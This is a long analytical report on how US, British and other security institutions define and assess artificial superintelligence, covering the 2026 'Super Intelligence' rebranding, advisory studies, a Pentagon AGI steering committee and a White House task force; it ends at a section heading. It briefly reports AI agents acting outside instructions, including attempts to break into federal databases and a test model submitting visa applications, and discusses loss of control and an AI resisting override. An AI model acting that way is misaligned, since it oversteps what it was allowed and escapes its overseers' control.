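# Artificial superintelligence in national security and defence analysis: what has been assessed and what remains speculative

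## What does superintelligence mean to security institutions?

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that would greatly exceed the best humans in nearly every kind of cognitive work, from physics and programming to planning a campaign or persuading an opponent. Nobody has built one, but intelligence agencies, defence ministries and security research institutes write about it because a state that owned such a machine might gain a military lead over every other state, and because the people who built it might fail to control it. Since September 2026, the US executive branch has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for artificial intelligence (AI) of every kind, including software that has been in service for years, so readers of American documents can confuse the two meanings. This report uses "superintelligence" only for the hypothetical machine and writes the American label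 as two capitalised words in quotation marks.

The idea is older than either word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a British mathematician and former Bletchley Park codebreaker, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", which is still the usual term for a hypothesised process in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

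Good's first step is close to true by definition, because a machine better than people at everything is better at designing machines. But this does not establish how quickly machines would improve. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or might have to wait for chips, electricity and slow physical experiments, and the gains would then shrink instead of accelerating. Much of the later disagreement is about whether Good's first step would lead to rapid improvement.

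The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave superintelligence its present sense. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The definition leaves open what the intellect would run on and whether it would be conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can, because they are not single intellects and perform badly at much that one person does easily. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) shortens the definition to any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Both versions require broad ability, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify. Nor would a system that found software flaws faster than any human specialist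 but did nothing else, even if it were militarily valuable.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, is a lower bar than superintelligence, but definitions vary. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale on which a "competent" general system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult over a wide range of non-physical tasks, while a superintelligence outperforms every human. Security writers have mostly been less exact. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used AGI in its 2024 annual report for systems that would equal or beat humans in all cognitive domains and outdo the sharpest minds at every task, which is superintelligence or very near it on Bostrom's definition. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security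 Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research institute with long ties to the Pentagon, uses AGI for human-level or even superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system could meet Mitre and Predd's definition of AGI and still fall far short of the commission's, so a forecast that AGI will arrive by a given year is hard to use until the forecaster defines the term.

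Several terms in the security debate build on these definitions. If an intelligence explosion happened inside one country, that country might obtain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Nuclear powers would be hard to dominate because they rely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Anyone who predicts a decisive advantage has to explain how the leader would overcome that capability. Rivals who believed the prediction might act before the leader gained the advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because others would sabotage it. Loss of control is a separate danger, in which an AI system acts outside human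 direction and people cannot readily regain control.

### How "Super Intelligence" became an official word

President Donald Trump renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in his address to the United Nations General Assembly, given on 22 September 2026 according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). Nobody had yet defined the new name, and the alternatives he had polled online the weekend before had no technical threshold either. The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump rechristens artificial intelligence as ‘super intelligence’, dismisses AI risk concerns* recounts that "Supreme Intelligence" dropped out after doing badly, which he attributed to its association with the Supreme Court, and that he then asked people to choose between "Superior" and "Extreme". RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes the speech at length, including his reason for the change, which was that the word "artificial"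 makes intelligence sound fake. Within hours, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that "super intelligence" was already a term of art.

A week later, on 29 September, Trump turned the announcement into policy with Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The full text appears in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Section 1, the statement of purpose, describes frontier systems that far exceed what the founders of the field envisaged and that increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". However, Section 3 defines "Super Intelligence" as the technologies that US law already covers as "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code, so the definition does not identify a new class of machine.

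That statutory definition is broad. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, it covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It does not require a system to outperform people at anything, so a junk mail filter plausibly qualifies.

Under Section 2, agencies are to use the name in correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents. They do not have to change earlier regulations, contracts or historical documents. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, adds that the order changes no statute, places no duty on private parties and carries no penalty. Trump has talked as though it went further. On 8 October he posted that people who keep saying "artificial intelligence"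 are "THE ENEMY", and The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports his later claim that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term mandatory. A binding rule for companies would probably need a formal rulemaking and could be challenged in court on free-speech grounds.

The definition may not last. Section 3 also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose statutory language that "reflects the capabilities described in section 1" and to say whether it should modify or supersede the existing definition of AI. Only Congress can enact such a change, and as Arnold & Porter note, the order leaves open whether the proposal will become public. A law based on the language of Section 1 could produce a third meaning, between all AI and Bostrom's hypothetical intellect.

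The armed services adopted the label in October. *A 'super' rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) quotes a Navy memo that requires all commands and personnel to use it immediately. The Navy tied the term to the same section of title 15, so its "Super Intelligence" means what the service previously called AI. The Marine Corps issued a similar message on 23 October, which left its rules on security, privacy, acquisition and responsible use unchanged, according to *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (The Vanguard USA). New bodies have also taken the name, including the Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, which *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported on 4 October.

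On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, founded in December 2021, the Super Intelligence Office. The department promised that existing programmes, solicitations and partnerships would continue without interruption (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Vincent (2026) states in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term marks no new technological milestone. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

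### One sentence, two readings

The renamed office's mission depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said in the November announcement that its mission is to "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence" and so to "ensure decisive military superiority across every domain".

Under the older meaning, Stanley would be saying that the United States has, or expects to have, a state-owned machine that outthinks the best humans at nearly everything, and that the Pentagon means to use it to dominate every rival on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks. The word "decisive" makes this worse because it recalls the term "decisive strategic advantage". A foreign intelligence analyst who read the sentence this way would have grounds for alarm, and a believer in MAIM might start to think about sabotage.

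Under Executive Order 14434, Stanley's sentence is about software the department already runs or is buying. The office supports the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that helps commanders combine intelligence and follow a battlefield, and the War Data Platform, a central store of the department's data. The office's predecessor also developed GenAI.mil, which gives service members access to commercial language models. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* mentions an $821 million order that the department placed in July with Accenture Federal Services for integration work on the data platform. By November, the same work by the same contractor was labelled "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. Stanley's claim is still ambitious, and nobody has shown that Maven delivers "decisive military superiority", but it describes what a procurement office hopes to achieve.

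The second reading is the right one, because the order fixes the meaning and the department itself said that its programmes had not changed. Most such sentences can be checked by putting "artificial intelligence" back in and seeing whether anything is lost. The Navy's request for "Super Intelligence" concepts to lay out equipment inside its planned SSN(X) attack submarine still makes sense as a request for AI design tools. The substitution also works in the other direction. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House order from June 2026, told officials to look for grant money for "advanced AI vulnerability detection". The same instruction drafted in October would have said "SI", and the same applicants could have applied. Trump made the same substitution at the UN when he began "Whoever wins AI" and corrected himself to "whoever wins super intelligence,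 wins".

What "superintelligence" means in a document depends on who wrote it as well as when, because the order binds only the executive branch. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that, after the November midterm elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. She also asked for a pause on advanced AI and a new federal department to regulate the industry, which would make little sense if the ban already covered every AI system in the country. She was using the older meaning, as do most scholars and research institutes. Press reports and translations can lose the distinction. UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office* prints Stanley's phrase as "sovereign superintelligence", with "superintelligence" as one word in lower case, though it explains that the technology community uses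 the term for a hypothetical system and that none exists.

### What each kind of document can establish

The Navy's instruction covers wargame documentation, strategic assessments and reports to Congress, so the label will appear in the documents where readers might look for official thinking about superintelligence. These documents differ in what they can prove, regardless of the terms they use.

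An intelligence assessment gives an agency's judgement, often based on secret sources. A directive requires American analysts to separate information from assumptions and to state how likely they think something is and how confident they are. An assessment is good evidence of what the agency believes, but outsiders usually cannot check its sources. Secret sources also help less on this subject than one might expect, because a spy can learn what a rival is building or intends, but not what a machine that does not exist would be able to do.

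Congress can also order a study by law, generally with a list of questions and a deadline. The study shows that a department has had to consider the matter, but its answers may be narrow or classified, and the department is often judging its own programmes. Future studies will probably mix old and new terms, since the Navy at least will keep citing statutes in their old wording until Congress amends them.

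Advisory reports come from appointed panels, such as the US-China commission, which hear witnesses and then make recommendations. The reports record what the members could agree on, and the government is free to ignore them. Think-tank papers carry even less authority but are often more useful, because they tend to lay out the whole argument where others can criticise it. Mitre and Predd, or Hendrycks and his co-authors, can show that their account of a danger is coherent, but good reasoning does not settle whether the AI system their argument starts from will ever exist.

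A tabletop exercise is a structured discussion in which participants play officials responding to an invented crisis. It can reveal confusion over who makes decisions, missing plans, or an unexpected temptation to escalate. The organisers decide beforehand what the AI in the scenario can do, so the exercise provides no evidence about what a real system could do.

Speeches are fairly good evidence of policy but the weakest evidence of capability. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot". He offered no measure of the lead, but he left little doubt that he wanted to keep it and did not intend to slow the industry down. Official websites once helped outsiders check such statements against budgets and the officers responsible. Vincent found that the Pentagon office's new site names only its two most senior officials, and spokespersons would not confirm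 who runs Maven.

One document can contain claims of very different strength, so each claim has to be graded separately. Three grades are enough for most purposes. A claim is measured if somebody observed what it describes in a test of an existing system or in a real event. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a model attack a simulated computer network and records how many steps the model completes. The result holds for that model on that network and might be different on a defended one.

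A claim is assessed if an institution has judged it and stated its evidence and reasoning, even if the judgement goes beyond what has been measured. For example, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024) that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the following two years. It gave separate reasons for capable states, organised criminals and less skilled hackers, so a critic could accept one part and dispute another. Later events could also show the whole judgement to be wrong.

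Speculative claims depend on a capability or effect that nobody has observed and that no stated test could yet check. One example is the claim that a superintelligence would let its owner find and destroy all of a rival's missile submarines at once, before any could fire. This may be true, but no superintelligence exists to test it with. Analysts who discuss it work under what decision theorists call deep uncertainty, meaning they cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. If an intelligence agency repeated the claim without adding evidence, it would give the claim authority, but the claim would still be speculative.

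## What has the US government officially assessed?

American government advisers have written about AGI since at least 2017. In less than eight years their conclusions moved from dismissal to a call for a crash programme, partly because powerful language models had arrived. But none of the advisers had a superintelligence to examine, so their conclusions also depended a good deal on whom they consulted and what their sponsors had asked.

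### Advisers and commissions, 2017 to 2024

JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists that has advised the Pentagon since 1960, produced the earliest of these studies. The Pentagon's research and engineering office had asked which AI research mattered for defence, and JASON responded in January 2017 with *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*, based on published work and briefings from researchers. The group expected deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, to matter a great deal to the armed forces. It regarded AGI as a small part of the field, with far more publicity than results. It reported that most computer scientists considered claims of an existential threat from AI uninformed at best, and it advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI work modest.

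This was a defensible reading in 2017, when the best-known systems could recognise images or play Go and nobody had shown a credible route from them to general ability. However, JASON did not consider what would happen to deterrence if the minority view turned out to be right. Its engineering warning has held up better. JASON found that deep networks were hard to verify, explain and repair, and easy for an opponent to fool, and it could support these findings with published experiments.

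In the defence act for fiscal year 2019, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to recommend how the country should develop AI for its security. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, chaired it. The commissioners reported in March 2021 that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and that China could overtake it within a decade if trends did not change. They recommended that the armed forces be ready to use AI by 2025 and that the government spend much more on research. They also recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

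The commissioners' final report is more than 700 pages long but contains little about AGI. They had reason to concentrate on software that departments could buy within a few years, because Congress wanted recommendations it could fund. The report includes no official view on whether anyone could control a superintelligence or how one would affect the nuclear balance.

The National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies, came a little closer to the subject in *Global Trends 2040*, published in spring 2021. The council publishes a Global Trends report about every four years, after consulting academics, companies and others around the world. This edition lists "runaway AI" among the existential risks that people could create, alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. The council called such events difficult to forecast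 and expensive to prepare for. It gave no probability for runaway AI, and none of its five scenarios for 2040 depends on superintelligence. It also stated that the report was not the coordinated view of the intelligence agencies. The mention of runaway AI is evidence that official forecasters thought the danger worth naming, but it supports few other conclusions.

In late 2022 the State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a small American company, to study the dangers of advanced AI, under a contract worth about $250,000. Gladstone interviewed more than 200 people, including staff of the leading AI companies, and published *Defense in Depth* in March 2024. It concluded that the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of control over it could, in the worst case, threaten human extinction, and it compared the possible effect of AGI on global security to that of nuclear weapons. It proposed emergency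 limits on how much computing power a company could use to train a model without government permission. The State Department did not adopt the conclusions or the proposal, and the report carries a disclaimer that its views are not those of the department or the US government.

Gladstone's interviews are good evidence of what people inside the companies feared, but many of them spoke anonymously, so readers cannot weigh their expertise or compare their reasons. Gladstone also asked some of them how likely it was that an AI incident would have global and irreversible effects during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4 to 20 per cent, and Gladstone warned that these estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident occurred that year, which is only weak evidence against an estimate of 20 per cent and almost none against an estimate of 4 per cent.

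Congressional leaders appoint the members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. In November 2024, the commission's top annual recommendation was that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for AGI and acquire it. Its definition of AGI was so demanding that it was in effect recommending a race to superintelligence. It also wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give the work the highest priority rating in the defence supply chain.

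The journalist Garrison Lovely argued that month that the commission had shown almost no evidence of a Chinese state race to AGI, even though its recommendation made little sense without one. China invests heavily in AI, but a government can spend heavily on surveillance, drones and chatbots without trying to build AGI. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also weak. By 1942 physicists had split uranium and measured the neutrons that could sustain a chain reaction, so they could estimate what a bomb would do. The commission had no comparable measurement for AGI.

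Jim Mitre of RAND had a different objection to a Manhattan-style effort, which he said might spur China to race too and so make the world less stable. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), an interview about the paper he wrote with Joel Predd, he granted that such an effort makes perfect sense for someone whose only concern is an American lead. He also objected that a moratorium would address the danger of a rogue AI but might let China or another country pull ahead and weaponize the technology. Mitre did not claim to know whether AGI was a few years away, a few decades away or impossible, but he asked the government, at a minimum, to take steps to avoid technological surprise.

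### What the intelligence agencies told Congress in 2026

The US intelligence agencies' main public document on threats is the *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) presents it as the work of the entire intelligence community, so it carries more authority than *Global Trends 2040*.

Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, summarised the assessment for the Senate intelligence committee on 18 March. Neither AGI nor superintelligence appears in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026). She called AI a defining technology, named China as the most capable competitor and expected AI to accelerate threats in cyberspace. Her evidence came from past events. In August 2025, hackers used an AI tool in an extortion operation against government, health care, emergency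 services and religious institutions, and combatants in recent conflicts had used AI to influence targeting and speed up decisions. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found the same themes in the written assessment and noted that the agencies had left out disinformation.

One sentence in Gabbard's statement comes close to addressing loss of control. She told the senators it would be critical for humans to remain in control of AI and of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She gave no example, likelihood or date. She also didn't begin the sentence with "the IC assesses", the phrase that introduces most of her main judgements, so it reads more like advice to policymakers than a finding.

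The agencies look further ahead on other subjects. Gabbard forecast that the number of missiles threatening the American homeland would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and she expected the first countries with quantum computers to gain an extraordinary advantage. Analysts have evidence to work from in both cases, but nothing comparable for superintelligence. Satellites can photograph missile factories and test launches, and mathematicians proved in the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer would break widely used codes.

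Gabbard's opening statement is a summary, so its omission of AGI does not prove that the full assessment never mentions it. But the statement covered Colombian gangs expanding into Asia and tension between Ethiopia and Eritrea. If the agencies had judged that China was close to superintelligence, she would very likely have mentioned it, unless the judgement was secret. Outside criticism also concerned more immediate dangers. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) faulted the agencies for understating cyber risks and China's strategy towards Taiwan.

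Congress has mostly pressed the agencies to use AI and to protect it. The House intelligence committee's bill would fund wider access to frontier models, create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community and expand the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA), according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. Section 6601 of the 2026 defence act, which is already law, bears more directly on the superintelligence debate. It requires the NSA to prepare guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The MAIM paper predicts sabotage by rivals, but the guidance would be just as useful to a company with ordinary trade secrets.

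### From an AGI committee to an "AI Futures" committee

The only American law in this record that orders a study of AGI began as the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced on 31 July 2025. It would have required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. In December, Congress passed a revised version as Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law, for fiscal year 2026. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, has the full text under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

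The committee's membership hardly changed. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The other members are the second-ranking officers of the services and the National Guard Bureau, the department's chief AI officer, and the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance. The secretary may add anyone from the department, but the list omits the Under Secretary for Policy, whose office handles defence strategy and nuclear deterrence. This omission is odd for a committee on AGI, since much of the security argument about AGI concerns deterrence.

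The committee's questions changed more.

| Subject | S. 2604, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of AGI | Systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | No definition |
| The Pentagon's policy | A strategy for adopting AGI | A policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, and a "risk-informed" strategy |
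| Rival states | Their trajectory "towards the goal of achieving" AGI | Their possible trajectories in using AI, including "any pursuit" of AGI |
| Human control | Ethical and policy guardrails | Guardrails for human decision-making, and the ability of people to override AI |
| Resources | New funding methods such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees | Broad needs for money, staff and infrastructure |
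| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

Rounds's text assumed that rivals were trying to build AGI and that the Pentagon would want to adopt it. The enacted wording turns the first assumption into a question, which is an improvement, because critics had found that the US-China commission's report lacked evidence of a Chinese race to build AGI. It also requires the Pentagon to consider the risks of adoption and how commanders would keep control.

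The loss of the definition is a step backwards. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* reported on the compromise text and used IBM's definition, under which AGI could match or exceed people at any task. Rounds had required only most tasks. The committee could choose either definition or neither, and depending on how demanding its choice is, the same evidence might lead it to report that AGI is almost here or decades away. The phrase "more advanced than any existing" is similarly unclear, because Congress did not fix a date for the comparison and companies release new models many times a year.

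Neither text contains the word "superintelligence". Rounds's phrase "match or exceed" would have covered it, and a committee that takes Section 1535 seriously could cover it too, because the law requires analysis of the technologies that could lead to AGI "across multiple time horizons" and of the threat from an adversary who used AGI. But the law does not require the committee to assess whether a rival would attack an American project to stop it. It addresses loss of control only in terms of misuse and override, so the committee could meet every requirement without considering an AI that resisted being overridden.

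The committee must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and expires on 31 December of that year. It must publish the unclassified part of its report, which would give outsiders their first chance to check how the Pentagon reasons about AGI. The rest may be in a classified annex.

### Did the committee meet?

The secretary had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public material as of 30 June showing whether it existed or had met. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, because the law does not require it to announce the committee to Congress or anyone else. In March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had written to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days.

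Even if the committee started on time, it would have few resources and little time. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. They worry that its senior members will delegate the work to subordinates, who could meet the legal requirements but postpone the hard disagreements. However, the Pentagon has used similar committees to push through software modernisation, and the eleven months between the report and the committee's expiry would give it time to put its findings into practice if someone in Congress kept asking about progress.

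A neighbouring provision, Section 1533, requires the Pentagon to develop a common framework for assessing its AI models, which could eventually supply some of the measurements needed to forecast AGI. But the framework is not due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to finish assessing its major systems. Systems with fewer than 500 users a year, or used only for research or testing, do not count as major. If the Pentagon ever had a prototype far more capable than its other systems, a small team would probably use it first, and both exclusions could exempt it from the mandatory assessments.

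Lawmakers then turned to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, discusses the drafts in the context of a year of public disagreement between Congress and the Pentagon. The House committee's version includes a programme to record and fix AI failures and vulnerabilities across the department. It also includes a framework for putting new models into service quickly, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* describes plans to use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) across the department and to permit a separate combatant command for autonomous systems.

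Both drafts also cover autonomous weapons. The House committee's draft would require the department to identify the human commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an autonomous system's use of force. The Senate committee's rules are much more detailed. Basumallik and colleagues list further provisions on adversaries' AI capabilities, but neither they nor MeriTalk reports a new study of AGI or an extension of the steering committee. The incident programme may be the most useful of these measures for judging loss of control, because it would collect real cases.

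None of this was law by the summer. The House passed its bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier over military action involving Iran and the size of the budget.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which uses the term in its official sense, without waiting for the Pentagon's committee. Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in August, leads it with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). The announcement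 followed several incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions, including attempts to break into federal databases.

POLITICO obtained the force's charter, and three people familiar with the discussions confirmed it was authentic. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian account of the document, describes a broad mandate to decide how government and industry should respond to AI's threats to national security and civil liberties. The force covers finance, energy, transport, farming and emergency services, with special attention to biological threats and the water supply. It must also consider standards for advanced models and the harm excessive regulation might do. The NSA and the health department have members on the force, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Sacks, Trump's previous AI coordinator, advise it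 from outside.

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the charter proposes to examine whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to get round their safeguards. For now, the force relies on warnings. In October, its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. The first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael is to build the reporting system.

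The force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the steering committee's report is due. Wiles can extend the period or hand the work to another agency. Press accounts differ on what the work will produce. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the force itself will report on risks, opportunities and the federal government's role. Stan describes a decision to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

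Only the last of those subjects obviously leads to the question of superintelligence, and even there the advisers could consider only present systems. They would have good reason to start with those, because investigators can reconstruct the recent incidents. As published accounts describe it, the charter doesn't require anyone to assess whether the same failures would grow worse in a far more capable machine.

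Clayton's position also makes the report harder to judge. A Director of National Intelligence normally tells the president what the agencies believe and leaves the choice of policy to others, but Clayton now has both roles. He is a corporate lawyer and former financial regulator, not an AI researcher, and he had already told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". That may be correct, but if his report repeats it as a finding, readers will need to see the agencies' evidence about China separately from his preference as chairman.

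Other departments are organising around the force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a Justice Department body, made public on 5 November, that acts as the department's point of contact and coordinates prosecutions involving AI. It targets foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI, so its work also concerns existing systems.

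### Racing or slowing down

Pentagon officials have been clearer about policy than about AGI. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what its makers intend. He may be right about an office assistant that drafts contracts, where a mistake does little harm and a person can correct it. His claim is much harder to defend for a superintelligence, because imperfect alignment could mean that nobody can correct its mistakes. Basumallik and colleagues, who quote the memo, contrast it with Congress's demand in the same defence act that the Pentagon weigh the harm from delay against the security risks of AI.

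In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower improvement of AI models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, rejected the idea on 23 September, hours before the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, was due in the United States. He called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, and insisted that the American industry was ahead and would stay there. He said that up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil, and that perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department had used AI before its launch. That is impressive growth in use, but the figures don't measure whether those people fight better or how close China is to the United States in AI.

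Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, took the same side. Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, a Hungarian report based on POLITICO's, says he described AI as a race that the United States must not lose, for both military and economic reasons. Kupor made the case with more concessions. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he argues that there is "no magical kill switch" and that adversaries would keep advancing if America slowed down. But he wants the government to be able to verify companies' safety claims itself, and he suggested outside auditors who would report to company boards.

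On the day of Stanley's speech, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place. Stanley's objection is strong against that bill alone, since an American law would not bind Chinese laboratories. It is much weaker against Sanders's other proposal, that Trump and Xi negotiate a joint pause and prohibit superintelligence. The dispute over that proposal is whether China would agree and whether either country could detect cheating, which neither Stanley nor Kupor addressed in the remarks MeriTalk reported. Both assumed that China would use a pause to pull ahead, but the Pentagon's findings on what rivals are pursuing, which Section 1535 requires, are not due until January.

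Other critics in Congress worried more about the Pentagon's own exposure than about China. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, warned that an AI that escaped control and broke into computer systems would endanger the Pentagon as much as any other organisation. He thought the department could be very good at assessing such risks but had so far avoided the responsibility. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for immediate legislation to create a new review procedure and include human judgement in the decisions of autonomous systems.

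Two House Democrats doubted that the Super Intelligence Force could do the job instead. Lori Trahan objected that it had no durable strategy backed by congressional authority, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or only publicity.

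## What have other governments and NATO said?

Congress is still waiting for the Pentagon's findings on AGI, but the British government has published a scenario in which AI outperforms experts at almost everything. It presented the scenario as a tool for testing policy and did not estimate how likely it was. China, Russia and NATO have also stated relevant positions, though much of what they have written is about faster weapons and ordinary automation.

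### Britain's defence planners

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) looks further ahead than the other British documents, to 2055. It links 22 trends to six drivers of change: rivalry between powers, population, climate, technology, the economy and energy, and inequality. Superintelligence is not one of the drivers, and AI is only part of the technology driver.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026) considers what the earlier report's five futures would mean for soldiers, sailors and aircrew. It calls a feature that appears in all five a "good bet", and separately lists developments it considers unlikely but very serious if they happened. Superintelligence, written as "artificial super intelligence", is on this list, in a single line about it replacing AGI and some actors adopting it more than others. The list also includes megacities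 that become military powers and general war in space. For everything on it, the ministry advises either making contingency plans or consciously accepting the risk of having none.

Elsewhere they describe the step from AGI to superintelligence as "feasible by 2040". The two statements are compatible, because something can be feasible but unlikely. But the claim is speculative, because the planners give no reasons for the date and define neither AGI nor superintelligence in their glossary.

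The planners are more specific about command. A person now often has to approve what a military AI system proposes. The planners expect that if AI verifiably outperformed people, commanders would move from approving each action to supervising, then to only starting the process, and in some circumstances would have no role. To verify this, a commander would need some way to check a system that reasons better than anyone testing it. The planners don't explain how to do this. They discuss poisoned data, sabotage and deception by enemy AI instead, which are already problems for much simpler systems.

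The planners' other forecasts also fit poorly with the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. One of their good bets is that technological superiority will be hard to maintain, and they expect any lead to be temporary. They suggest that success may depend less on owning the best technology than on combining many systems and adapting quickly. If superintelligence gave its owner a lasting lead, this forecast would be wrong, which is presumably why the planners put superintelligence on a separate list.

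### The "Take-Off" scenario

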